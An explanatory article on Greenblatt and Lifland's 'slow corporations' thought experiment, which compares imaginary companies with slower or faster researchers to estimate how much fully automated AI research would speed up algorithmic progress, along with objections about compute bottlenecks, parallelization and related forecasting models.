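# The "slow corporations" argument about faster AI researchers

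## The three companies and the argument

The "slow corporations" argument is a thought experiment about how quickly artificial intelligence would improve once AI systems did all AI research. Opinions on this differ widely. Hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, each thinking many times faster than a person, might fit decades of work into a year. But AI research depends on experiments that need computer chips, and automating its research staff does not give a company more chips. The argument first considers how badly a company would do if its researchers were slower, fewer and less able than usual, then uses that to estimate how well a company with faster, more numerous and better researchers would do.

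The argument comes from *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland. An "intuition pump" is a thought experiment meant to bring out a judgement the reader already half holds. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote most of the piece with help from Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project. The estimates, given in the first person singular, are Greenblatt's, and he offers no measurements. The piece was on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who work on AI risk, by 15 May 2025, when another post there linked to it. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, published it on its blog as a guest post on 19 May.

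### Basic terms

In AI, "compute" means computing power. Greenblatt and Lifland measure it in H100s, a chip Nvidia makes for AI work, and in H100-years, the computing one such chip does in a year. AI improves partly because companies use more compute and partly because researchers find better methods, which get more out of the same compute. The argument is about the pace of this second kind of improvement, called algorithmic progress.

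A research workforce can be better because its members work faster (serial speed), because more of them work at once (parallel labour), or because they are more talented. The "speed-up" is how many times faster algorithmic progress is with a changed workforce than at an ordinary company.

### The table

Greenblatt and Lifland describe three imaginary companies. The LessWrong version has the full specification:

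| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands for | NormalCorp with slower, fewer and less able staff | A future frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable models | A future company with fully automated AI research |
| Time to work on AI research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of a frontier AI company | Like current frontier companies after rapid expansion | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
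| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

Greenblatt pictures NormalCorp's staff as having a core of around 300 experienced people and perhaps a fifth of the thousand best in the world. The rest are closer to typical technology employees, whom the company hired over a few years at high salaries. SlowCorp has no one above or below the median, though Greenblatt thinks losing the people below it matters less than losing the best people.

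The rows for time and chips, which give AutomatedCorp fifty years and hardly any hardware, make sense from the researchers' point of view. Suppose that each company really has 10 million H100s and one calendar year. An AI that thinks 50 times faster than a person does fifty years of work in that year, but the chips that run its experiments are no faster than before. To the AI they seem 50 times slower, so 10 million of them deliver only what 200,000 would deliver to a human researcher. At SlowCorp the effect is reversed. The year feels like a week to its researchers, and each chip seems 50 times faster.

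Automating research changes the workforce but not the stock of chips, so total compute is the same in every column. If AutomatedCorp also had more hardware, nobody could tell how much of its lead came from its researchers.

Greenblatt warns against reading the table too literally. A literal reading would let AutomatedCorp spend five of its fifty years on a single training run with 50,000 H100s. In calendar time, that run would take a tenth of a year and need 2.5 million H100s running in parallel, which is possible only if the computation can be split up that far. He asks readers to ignore any such advantage, along with the difficulty SlowCorp would have spreading its computing across 500 million chips within a week.

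Total researcher-years and compute per researcher are not in the table but can be calculated from it. SlowCorp's 800 people put in about 15 researcher-years during their week, compared with 4,000 for NormalCorp's staff and 10 million for AutomatedCorp's AIs. NormalCorp therefore has about 260 times as many researcher-years as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as many as NormalCorp. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per researcher, NormalCorp has 2,500, and AutomatedCorp has one. A commenter on LessWrong also calculated the SlowCorp figure and asked what anyone would do with so many H100s.

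AutomatedCorp's researchers are programs, so they need chips to run on. Greenblatt supposes they take up a fifth of the company's compute, or about ten real H100s for each copy running at 50 times human speed. The table does not subtract this fifth. Subtracting it would leave 8 million H100-years for experiments and training, which is a small correction compared with the other differences.

He also supposes that by this stage better methods have greatly reduced the computation that experiments need. A training run that produces a model roughly as useful as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might take only 15,000 H100-hours, or about a week on 100 chips. A researcher with one H100 would still need about twenty months of subjective time to complete such a run.

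Even if 200,000 copies of the same AI each matched the best human researcher, together they could do worse than a group of people, because the copies might think alike and miss ideas that a more varied group would find. Greenblatt also assumes that AutomatedCorp has overcome this problem well enough for it to make little difference.

### The argument step by step

With the companies in place, the reasoning is short:

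1. SlowCorp would achieve far less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything that SlowCorp does in its week.
2. The step from NormalCorp up to AutomatedCorp resembles the step from SlowCorp up to NormalCorp. Researchers again get 50 times more time, and they are again more numerous and more able. Improving the workforce should therefore help about as much as an equal worsening would hurt. This is the symmetry premise.
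3. AutomatedCorp should therefore make algorithmic progress at least about 10x as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is around 20x.

Greenblatt's guess about SlowCorp is an intuition, and a fairly cautious one. SlowCorp has about 260 times fewer researcher-years than NormalCorp and has lost all of its best people, but Greenblatt guesses that it would fall behind by a factor of ten or more, which allows for compute to make up for much of the missing labour. By the same logic, someone who thinks SlowCorp would produce a fiftieth of what NormalCorp does should expect a speed-up well above 10x. Greenblatt gives no calculation for moving from "at least 10x" to a best guess of 20x.

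NormalCorp's workforce is five times the size of SlowCorp's, and AutomatedCorp's is fifty times the size of NormalCorp's. Greenblatt made the second gap larger because extra researchers probably become less useful as their number rises.

The reasoning also works in the opposite direction, as Greenblatt and Lifland point out in their opening paragraph. If readers think 800 ordinary researchers with 500 million chips would get nearly as far in a week as NormalCorp gets in a year, they should expect automation to add little, since on this view labour never held progress back. So the argument does not by itself establish that automation would speed up progress. It is aimed at people who believe both that a downgrade to SlowCorp would be crippling and that an upgrade to AutomatedCorp would make little difference. They have to explain why better labour stops helping much at about the level of present-day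 human researchers. One possible explanation is that companies already balance their spending on staff and chips, so that a large surplus of either goes to waste.

The AI Futures Project itself published an estimate close to Greenblatt's. Scott Alexander (2025) reported in *Why America Wins*, a 24 April post on the project's blog, that progress speeds up by 25x in a model where AIs enlarge the pool of research talent 1,000 times and each one is as productive as the best human researchers. Alexander presented the number as evidence of how tightly compute constrains research, since so much extra talent added so little speed. Greenblatt's 20x can be read the same way, because although it is a very large speed-up, it is less than a hundredth of the increase in researcher-years. The agreement between the two numbers is limited evidence for either, because Lifland worked on both projects.

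### Where the idea and the figures came from

Greenblatt had already made a smaller version of the argument in a LessWrong comment, which the published piece links to. He was replying to a post by the researcher Tom Davidson on whether a shortage of compute would prevent AI progress from becoming self-reinforcing. He objected to a formal model in which fixed compute caps the gain from extra labour.

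The comment describes a company that has all of OpenAI's resources but employs only aliens. Their brains work 10x slower than human brains, and their best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt thought this company would progress much more slowly than OpenAI, maybe 10x more slowly, partly because of the lower speed and partly because of the lower ability. He argued by symmetry that a company whose employees were 10x faster than OpenAI's, and all as good as its best, should perhaps progress 10x faster or more. He wrote that it would be surprising if the returns to speed and ability stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's researchers.

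The published version keeps this structure but changes the quantities. The difference in speed grows from 10x to 50x, the number of researchers also varies, and a company with a week to work replaces the aliens.

The description of AutomatedCorp follows *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario. Greenblatt says that 200,000 copies at 50 times human speed are basically the scenario's estimates for the point at which AI systems become superhuman researchers, and that his own estimates are similar. Ftrain's *The Prophets and the Giants* (2025) quotes a passage from the scenario with a somewhat larger workforce, 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, so that inside the company "a year passes every week".

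AutomatedCorp need not represent the first day of full automation. The first AI systems able to do the whole job might be expensive to run, so there would be fewer of them and they would be slower. Greenblatt expects costs to fall quickly after that and does not think the delay changes his conclusions much.

### What hangs on the answer

Greenblatt calls the size of this speed-up the biggest crux in judging whether automated research would bring much faster AI progress. If it is above 20x, he thinks it would be "somewhat hard" for other factors to keep the next year's overall AI progress below three years' worth. Overall progress includes gains from more compute and data as well as from better methods.

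Three years is a lower bound, and it is far below twenty for two reasons. The speed-up applies only to algorithmic progress, so new chips contribute no sooner, and improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. But better algorithms also produce smarter, faster and cheaper AI researchers, which can speed up the work again. Greenblatt accepts that someone could believe in a high initial speed-up and still expect diminishing returns to cancel it quickly, though he finds that unlikely. In the LessWrong discussion he used a lower threshold, writing that anyone who expects more than 15x in this scenario should think a software intelligence explosion likely. This term means AI progress in which better software leads to further improvements without more hardware.

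How much three or four extra years of progress would matter depends on how much AI advances in an ordinary year. Greenblatt measures this against the distance from o3, an OpenAI model that was new when he wrote, to fully automated AI research. If companies cover that distance in four years, another four years' worth of progress is a very large step. He therefore expects short timelines and fast subsequent progress to go together, more because short timelines would be evidence that each year brings a lot of progress than because they would cause it. The amount of progress in a year also changes over time. He expects AI progress to slow from about 2030, when investment and chip manufacturing reach their limits, so the same burst of research would equal more years of progress at the 2031 pace than at the 2024 pace.

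The forecast of three years of progress in one applies only if AI systems matching AutomatedCorp's arrive before 2032 and the company that has them proceeds at full speed, with no external blockers such as a government order to stop.

The date no longer looks ambitious by the AI Futures Project's own forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028, and reported that Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. AutomatedCorp's AIs must be more capable than that, since they have to match the best people at research as well as programming. Lifland's median would leave about a year and a half to get from an automated coder to AIs that can do both.

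## Whether slowing down and speeding up are mirror images

Greenblatt's estimate of 20x depends on the symmetry premise. SlowCorp's poor progress in a week is evidence about AutomatedCorp only if the things that hold SlowCorp back have counterparts that would help AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland leave doubters to explain any asymmetry, but they also suggest several possible reasons for one, besides the diminishing returns to headcount that their table already allows for.

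### Working time and talent

People may get more than 50 times as much done in a year as in a week, because they need time to get started and lose time when they switch tasks. Greenblatt suggests three ways to handle this: ignore these costs, give SlowCorp two weeks with the same total compute, or ask how long its staff would need to match NormalCorp. The choice can matter a good deal, because if getting started takes up half of the first week, a second week triples the useful working time.

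Long stretches of work might give AutomatedCorp a bonus that matches SlowCorp's handicap, since fifty unbroken years could be worth more than fifty separate ones. Greenblatt still expects the cut from a year to a week to be more "brutal" than the difference between one year and fifty, so by his account part of SlowCorp's handicap has no matching benefit for AutomatedCorp.

The changes in talent do not match either. SlowCorp loses its best people but keeps the same median, while AutomatedCorp keeps the same best people and raises everyone else to their level. If progress depends on a few outstanding researchers, losing them does great damage, but having 200,000 of them may add much less. To make the changes symmetrical, Greenblatt suggests measuring the gap in ability between the median researcher and the best few, then making every SlowCorp researcher worse, and every AutomatedCorp researcher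 better, by that amount. AutomatedCorp's best researchers would then be far better than any human.

He decided against the symmetrical version because abilities within the human range are easier to picture. He also expects the first fully automated companies to have many AIs that match the best humans, rather than a few that far surpass them. But the symmetrical version would support an estimate for a company with superhuman researchers, and the 20x figure is for a company without them.

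### Balanced spending

If NormalCorp's managers spend sensibly, their next dollar gains them about as much whether it goes to chips or salaries, so the company has no great surplus of chips or staff. SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp both upset this balance. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, which takes land and water. With a hundredth of the usual water, a farm would produce far less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water on the same land would add little. Sensible spending would itself bring a company to the point where more of one input alone stops helping much, so the objection does not depend on a coincidence.

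Greenblatt doubts that this makes a big difference. He points out that the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the current era of AI. If research worked well only within a narrow range of ratios of compute to researchers, the field should have left that range long ago. He adds that AI companies effectively cannot pay for faster or much better employees, so they never set their researchers' speed of thought to suit their compute.

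The second point is weaker. A company that cannot buy faster researchers can still buy the number of chips that suits the researchers it has.

The history of compute is better evidence. In the earlier comment about a company staffed by aliens, Greenblatt guessed that the labour in frontier AI research had grown by three or four orders of magnitude over roughly the same period. Compute per researcher has therefore grown at least a thousandfold. AutomatedCorp has 1/2,500 of NormalCorp's compute per researcher-year, which would return it to near a ratio at which people have already done successful AI research. However, the experiments that mattered in 2012 were tiny by today's standards, and AutomatedCorp might need much larger ones.

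The question of balance also came up in a LessWrong discussion about Ege Erdil, a researcher who had argued that transformative AI was probably decades away. One commenter imagined a civilisation in which everyone thought 50 times more slowly and the cleverest person was like today's median human. The commenter expected technology to advance much more slowly there, and thought Erdil's view implied otherwise. Another commenter doubted that Erdil would accept that implication, and noted that the example slowed down too many people, including workers at Nvidia and its suppliers, so there would be less compute within a couple of years. A fair test would slow down only the AI researchers, as SlowCorp does.

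The second commenter then suggested Erdil might say that labour and compute are complements, meaning that extra labour is worth little without extra compute. Slower researchers could then hold progress back a great deal even if faster ones added little. But why would today's ratio of labour to compute be right at the point where faster labour stops helping?

The commenter tentatively suggested that if extra people are a good substitute for speed, companies with researchers 50 times slower might hire 100 times as many and lose little. But their wage bills would then far exceed their spending on chips, and it would be an odd coincidence that real companies spend similar amounts on each. The wheat example suggests a simpler answer: companies keep buying chips until more chips are worth no more to them than more staff. Even so, balanced spending does not show how quickly the gains from faster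 labour would shrink.

Both commenters were guessing at Erdil's views. He may disagree with Greenblatt for a different reason. He expected the first AIs able to do all remote work to be not much faster than humans at most tasks, while AutomatedCorp's AIs are assumed to be 50 times faster.

### The slow aliens

Greenblatt's most general defence of the symmetry premise is another thought experiment. He imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans and whose AI researchers are only as good as the median human researcher. They have about as much compute as humans. An ordinary alien company is therefore much like SlowCorp, and the aliens' idea of a company with automated research is something like NormalCorp.

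An alien sceptic could say that chips already limit progress, so faster researchers would add little. On Greenblatt's estimate, the sceptic would be wrong by a factor of ten. Humans considering AutomatedCorp might be making the same mistake. Greenblatt argues that they should expect the two jumps to be about equal unless they have some reason to think their position differs from the aliens'.

This assumes that people do not know how close they are to the limits of what better labour can do. Such limits presumably exist, since researchers who had done all the useful theory and worked out the best experiments in advance would gain little by thinking even faster. Greenblatt sees no particular reason to believe that human researchers are near that point. If better labour keeps helping for five jumps of this size and then stops, a civilisation that has made between one and five of them, and has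 no idea how many, should put the chance that the next one fails to help at one in five.

Gradually diminishing returns are a bigger problem for the argument. Suppose three successive jumps speed up progress by 20x, 10x and 5x. After the first, the aliens would expect another 20x and get 10x. After the second, humans would expect another 10x and get 5x. Neither group is in a special position, but by assuming symmetry, both would expect twice the speedup they get. The unequal gaps in headcount allow for diminishing returns to adding people, but Greenblatt makes no similar allowance for speed.

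He says evidence could defeat the argument only if it showed that returns to labour fall off at about the present human level, or established how labour and compute combine in AI research. Comparisons with other fields would not be enough, because the aliens could make the same comparisons and reach the same conclusion. The evidence would have to come from a detailed account of how AI research works or from experiments that vary the labour and measure the results.

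Greenblatt is sceptical of detailed accounts, such as the view that companies already use their chips about as well as anyone could. He does not see how someone could be confident of this without running the experiments. Anyone who holds this view would also have to accept that researchers in SlowCorp's world would have seen different evidence and reached a different conclusion.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes tests that include giving researchers randomised compute budgets. Such budgets would vary chips rather than labour, but they could still help, because a team that kept its staff and lost half its chips would be closer to AutomatedCorp's ratio of chips to labour. The drop in the team's output would show how much the chips mattered.

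Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), replied to Greenblatt's original comment about aliens that he thought some evidence was already available, because AI researchers say they want more compute. Aliens too slow to use the chips they already had would not ask for more, so humans can tell they are not in the aliens' position. It might be a strange coincidence that labour helps up to the present human level and not much beyond, but the demand for compute would be evidence that it is real.

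Davidson himself did not find this fully convincing. He thought the aliens could probably use more compute by running every experiment at large scale or searching automatically through possible model designs. He noted that evolution had got results from trial and error with almost no thought. He concluded that the alien example was probably the strongest argument against the version of the compute objection he was defending, but not a devastating one.

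### Methods suited to today's ratio

The strongest objection in the LessWrong comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* is that SlowCorp has the wrong methods for its situation. AI companies have developed methods suited to today's ratio of labour to compute. SlowCorp suddenly has 625,000 H100s per researcher but only a week to use them, and training a large model ordinarily takes longer than that. The commenter expected such a company to "flounder and die immediately".

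A company that had always worked under these constraints would do better. The commenter imagined that its large training runs would use far more chips in parallel and finish in a day. It would have invested heavily in automatic ways to choose training settings and predict how methods perform at larger scales. Models that improve their answers by computing for longer would have arrived a year or two earlier. Progress would still be slower than in the real world, but the commenter could not guess by how much.

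SlowCorp is slow because it has less labour and because its methods do not suit the labour it has. Only the first reason has a mirror image, because AutomatedCorp gains labour but not better-suited methods. If anything, today's methods would suit AutomatedCorp badly too, though its researchers have fifty subjective years to change them. The objection therefore shows that a SlowCorp dropped into today's world is a poor guide to AutomatedCorp's speed-up, but not that the speed-up would be small. If a well-adapted SlowCorp would be only four times slower than NormalCorp, the symmetry premise supports a speed-up of about 4x instead of 10x.

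The growth of compute since AlexNet does not answer this objection because, as the commenter pointed out, that growth was gradual and the field adapted along the way.

Greenblatt's slow aliens avoid the problem, since they would have developed their methods at their own speed. They are in effect the well-adapted SlowCorp that the commenter asked for. But Greenblatt's tenfold estimate came from picturing a version of a human company, and few readers have any intuition for how an alien AI industry would perform. The commenter tried to imagine the adapted company's world and gave up, writing "who even knows what that world looks like".

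### The length of a training run

Another commenter objected to the way the table handles time. A company generally cannot make a training run ten times shorter by using ten times as many chips, because the chips have to exchange data and the exchange becomes the bottleneck. Having 500 million chips for a week is therefore much worse than having 200,000 chips for fifty years, even though the total compute is the same. To remove the difference, the commenter drew up a table in which all three companies have the same calendar time and the same chips:

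| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 50 years | 50 years | 50 years |
| H100s | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| When they work | One 4-hour session a year | 40 hours a week, one month a year | All the time |

The quality of the staff is unchanged. SlowCorp's researchers still put in about a week of continuous work each, 200 hours in all, but their experiments can now run for a year between sessions. The commenter thought this SlowCorp would get a lot more done than the original one, though still far less than AutomatedCorp. The new table is also closer to what automation would do, which is to change how much thinking researchers can fit in while the same chips run. A third commenter independently suggested something similar, that automation provides more people who can effectively think for longer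 between experiments.

Greenblatt replied that the post already asks readers to ignore differences in how long a computation takes. He suggested another way to do this, which is to imagine that every company has 10 million chips, with SlowCorp's 50 times faster than an H100 and AutomatedCorp's 50 times slower. The commenter answered that SlowCorp would then also need networking equipment 50 times better, deliveries of parts 50 times faster, and permission to collect data from websites 50 times as quickly. The response was that these probably matter little over a year, though the website data might be an exception.

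The commenter agreed that readers should ignore all this but "couldn't actually turn all of those intuitions off". This is a real weakness because the argument's only evidence is the reader's intuition. Someone who knows how long training runs take may find SlowCorp's week hopeless for reasons unrelated to its researchers, and so overestimate AutomatedCorp's speed-up. The awkward one-week deadline and the unsuitable methods also inflate the estimate. Greenblatt's guess is cautious enough to leave some room for such errors, but he does not say how much of the tenfold gap he attributes to labour alone.

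## Faster researchers compared with more researchers

AutomatedCorp's workforce is faster, larger and better than NormalCorp's, and Greenblatt's estimate of 10x to 20x covers all three changes together, so it doesn't show what speed alone would do. The effect of speed matters because a company with a fixed number of chips can choose between running a few AI researchers very fast and running many of them slowly. It also matters because several common objections to automated research are really objections to large teams, and are weaker against fast ones.

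The 50x speed figure combines several factors. In a footnote to *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt attributes a factor of 3 to working around the clock. Part of the remaining 17x or so comes from better coordination and from sharing work with weaker models, which can finish easy tasks sooner. An AutomatedCorp researcher therefore thinks less than 17 times as fast as a person, though Greenblatt does not divide the figure further. Better coordination would normally count as an advantage of AI teams, but the 50x already includes it, so anyone who also uses it to argue that AIs lose little by working in parallel is counting it twice.

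### The parallelization exponent

Doubling a research staff usually helps less than doubling everyone's speed, because people duplicate each other's work and spend time keeping each other informed. Economists often describe this loss with a parallelization exponent, λ. Multiplying the number of researchers by n has the same effect as multiplying their speed by n^λ. If λ is 1, doubling the staff helps as much as doubling their speed. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to match a doubling of speed, and if λ is 0, extra researchers add nothing.

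Greenblatt used this idea to set the headcounts in his table. They correspond roughly to a λ of 0.7 for the step from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for the step from 4,000 to 200,000. Since 5^0.7 is about 3.1 and 50^0.3 is about 3.2, each step is equivalent to about a threefold increase in speed.

A workforce's effective labour combines its speed and its number of researchers, with NormalCorp's set at 1. AutomatedCorp has about 160x as much, before any allowance for talent. The extra researchers alone would give it about 3x, much less than the 50x it would get from speed alone.

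One LessWrong commenter thought a 10x speed-up was more likely than 20x because large projects are so hard to divide up and manage. Greenblatt agreed that the penalties for large projects might be severe, but pointed out that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also faster and more capable. He wrote that with λ at 0.4, 50 times as many workers would be worth only about a 5x increase in speed, whereas AutomatedCorp gets 50x directly. He chose 0.4 because it was around the harshest penalty he had heard of, and he believed it came from studies of software engineering. His own table uses 0.3, an even harsher penalty, so it already makes a large allowance for the commenter's concern.

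### Ten million slow researchers or 200,000 fast ones

Greenblatt mentions that the compute AutomatedCorp uses to run its researchers could instead run about 10 million at human speed. He does not compare that workforce with the 200,000 fast researchers, so the calculations below are not his, but the exponent makes them simple.

Take λ as 0.4. Ten million researchers are 2,500 times NormalCorp's 4,000, and 2,500^0.4 is about 23. AutomatedCorp's 200,000 are 50 times as many as NormalCorp's and 50 times as fast, which gives 50 × 50^0.4, or about 240. Both workforces do the same total amount of thinking in a year, yet the fast one has ten times the effective labour. In general the advantage of speed is 50^(1−λ), and it shrinks as λ approaches 1:

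| λ | 10 million at human speed | 200,000 at 50x speed | Advantage of the fast workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10x | 160x | 15x |
| 0.4 | 23x | 240x | 10x |
| 0.5 | 50x | 350x | 7x |
| 0.7 | 240x | 770x | 3x |
| 0.9 | 1,100x | 1,700x | 1.5x |
| 1.0 | 2,500x | 2,500x | None |

The table is somewhat unfair to the slow workforce, because human-speed AIs would work nights and weekends too. If both workforces get the factor of 3 for longer hours, the slow option becomes about 3.3 million AIs, each working three people's hours. At a λ of 0.4 they are worth about 44x, and the fast workforce is ahead by a factor of five instead of ten.

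Running an AI slowly also uses chips more efficiently, which Greenblatt leaves out of his figure of 10 million copies. How much this matters depends heavily on λ. If λ is 0.7, the company could match the fast workforce if it could fit about five times as many slow copies on the same chips. If λ is 0.4, it would need about 350 times as many, or 3.5 billion copies.

These numbers measure effective labour, but algorithmic progress also depends on experiments. Greenblatt expects a speed-up of 10x to 20x from a company with 160x effective labour and better staff, which implies that progress rises roughly with the square root of effective labour. By that rule, 23x and 240x effective labour would speed up progress by about 5x and 15x. The fast company would still be ahead, but by a factor of about three instead of ten.

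### Duplicated work and similar minds

The commenter who preferred 10x also said that a thousand AI research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over. The commenter added that the difficulty of deciding what each group should work on and combining the results might grow faster than the number of groups.

Copies of a single AI are especially likely to repeat each other. Greenblatt sets this problem aside, but Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, discusses it in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He calls the lack of diversity among present AIs a severe limitation. Even if every copy of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, he writes, the copies would share their biases. He adds that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer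 to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he thinks AI teams could eventually be more varied than human ones, because developers can alter neural networks far more freely than anyone can alter a brain.

Duplication lowers the exponent λ, and speed has the greatest advantage when λ is low. But if 200,000 researchers all overlook the same idea, they will still overlook it when they work 50 times faster.

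Another LessWrong commenter pressed this point by asking how a society of AIs would notice what it was not thinking of, or ask a question that its existing approach left no room for. The commenter argued that people have to learn to step outside a way of looking at a problem, and that current training methods encourage this ability much less. If the hardest conceptual questions depend on it, speeding up everything else will not remove the main obstacle. The commenter still expected a large speed-up, though not from easy parallel work.

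Greenblatt asked why this should trouble AIs more than humans, who also get stuck in their assumptions. He thought the objection amounted to rejecting his premise that the AIs match the best human researchers. If they do, he expected them to handle the problem better than people, because others can reproduce their work more easily and they would be willing to run experiments on their own methods. He conceded that the first AIs to fully automate research might be less flexible than people and worse at noticing patterns, and might compensate with speed and knowledge. It would then matter how quickly further research could remove the weakness. The commenter agreed that this was the question to examine. Their dispute is therefore mostly about whether the first fully automated company would really be an AutomatedCorp, and less about how fast an AutomatedCorp would progress.

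### Work that has to happen in order

One commenter proposed drawing simplified trees of research, with each discovery joined to the earlier ones it requires, to see how the tree's shape affects the speed-up. A large workforce can pursue many branches of a wide tree and go around any that get stuck, but most of the workforce has to wait if the tree is deep and narrow. The commenter thought that people who disagreed about the speed-up were often just picturing different trees.

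Greenblatt doubted that such models, except those of how well AIs might coordinate, would add much to what people could learn from how far AI companies already do research in parallel, or from the estimates economists use. The trees still help to distinguish the effect of faster researchers from that of more researchers. A large workforce doesn't help much with a deep tree, but fast researchers get through every step sooner, as long as the steps consist of thinking rather than waiting for an experiment to finish.

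Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues for an extreme version of the deep-tree view. The argument starts from Amdahl's law in computing, which implies that if a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, no number of helpers can make the whole job more than ten times faster. Liang treats routine research work as the part that helpers can share and new insight as the part that they cannot, since each breakthrough depends on understanding the last. On this view, inventing new AI architectures and training methods is almost entirely insight, so extra copies of an AI would hardly help. Liang writes that "the speedup comes from clock speed, not parallelism", so an AI that thinks 100 times faster than a person could still get through a year's worth of insight in a few days.

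If that is right, λ is close to zero for the most important work. Ten million AIs at human speed would do that work no better than NormalCorp's 4,000 people. AutomatedCorp would keep its full 50x from speed and lose only the 3x that Greenblatt attributes to having more researchers, so a view that seems to count against explosive progress would leave most of AutomatedCorp's advantage intact.

The evidence for Liang's argument is thin. Liang assumes that insight is sequential and works out the consequences, and the paper's simulations run the model without testing it. The model describes people directing AI assistants and deliberately leaves out AIs that pursue their own goals. To reach conclusions about self-improving AI, Liang must reinterpret "human effort" as the AI's own sequential thinking. The paper responds to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former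 OpenAI researcher, who have both predicted that huge numbers of AIs will compress decades of research. It does not discuss Greenblatt's three companies.

Trammell does not discuss them either, but he objects to the form of the exponent. With any λ above zero, a company can make its effective labour as large as it likes by adding enough researchers. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. He proposes that there is a limit at any moment to how much research effort people or AIs can use at once. The limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. His example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents.

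What happens after automation then depends on how quickly that technology improves:

- If it keeps pace with the growth of the research workforce, the ceiling never matters and the usual forecasts of accelerating progress stand.
- If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than the workforce grows, progress still explodes, but takes longer to do so.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but does not make it keep rising.

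Trammell expects AIs to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with existing copies' knowledge and share code and experimental records without years of training. He therefore allows for a large one-off rise in the ceiling when AIs take over the research, but doesn't estimate how high it would go. If the new ceiling were below 200,000 researchers, Greenblatt's estimate would not fall much, because he expects the increase from 4,000 to 200,000 to add little. The ceiling would matter more later, when better algorithms would let the company run many more copies on the same chips.

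Trammell proposes settling the question with experiments. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small program for training language models, train a model faster, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. They would have to separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the tendency of any problem to get harder as the easy improvements run out. In an accompanying paper, he also suggests examining the improvements people have already made to NanoGPT. Those that work independently could have been found at the same time, while those that build on one another probably had to be found in order.

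### The AI Futures Project's later model

Lifland, who helped Greenblatt with the post, was later the first author of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which forecasts how AI research will speed up as AIs take it over. It deals with the same questions as the post but uses equations instead of imaginary companies, though many of its numbers are still guesses.

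The model splits research into coding, meaning everything involved in carrying out experiments, and research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. According to a summary by a researcher who talked it through with Lifland, λ is about 0.5 by default and applies to coding. Taste is instead averaged across a company's researchers, so 200,000 identical AIs have no better taste than one. Someone at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. The summary's writer objected to the averaging because a few outstanding people can set the direction for a whole company. One of the modellers replied that they had meant to change it but had run out of time.

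In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that unlimited coding labour would speed up AI research by perhaps 15x if research taste stayed as it is today. Beyond that point, the company could write any program instantly but would have no more compute for experiments and no better idea of which ones to run. Improving taste has a more direct effect, because a fivefold improvement gets five times as much value from the same experiments. Lifland therefore expects taste to be the main cause if AI takes off very fast. His median for the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence is two years, but his 80th percentile is about ten.

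The model allows only a partial comparison of faster researchers with more researchers. It treats both as extra coding labour, so with unlimited coding labour both reach the same 15x limit. The summarised equations have no separate term for a researcher with good taste who thinks faster, which is much of what AutomatedCorp's extra years are supposed to provide. But they do suggest that the quality of AutomatedCorp's staff, as distinct from their speed or number, could account for a good part of its lead.

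### Experiments with small teams of AI agents

Recent experiments with AI agents provide some evidence on these arguments, though none tests the post directly. The closest is *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compared one agent working for a long time with four agents working separately for a quarter as long each, on the same total budget. If λ is below 1, the single agent should have done better, since it could build on four times as many steps in a row. But the four agents had better average results on three of the four tasks, including a 21% higher score on a programming contest problem.

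Long memories caused the problem. As an agent's record of past attempts grew, its changes to the code shrank from around 100 lines to a few, and on one task the single agent finished 532 of 763 turns without proposing anything new. When Tan and colleagues took an agent that had stalled on the contest problem and erased everything except its best solution, it improved by a further 4.5%, compared with 1.6% when it kept its memory. So present agents cannot turn extra years of thought into progress as reliably as Greenblatt's table requires. AutomatedCorp's AIs match the best human researchers and presumably would not have this problem. On the fourth task, training a small language model, which was the closest of the four to real AI research, the parallel agents did no better than the single agent.

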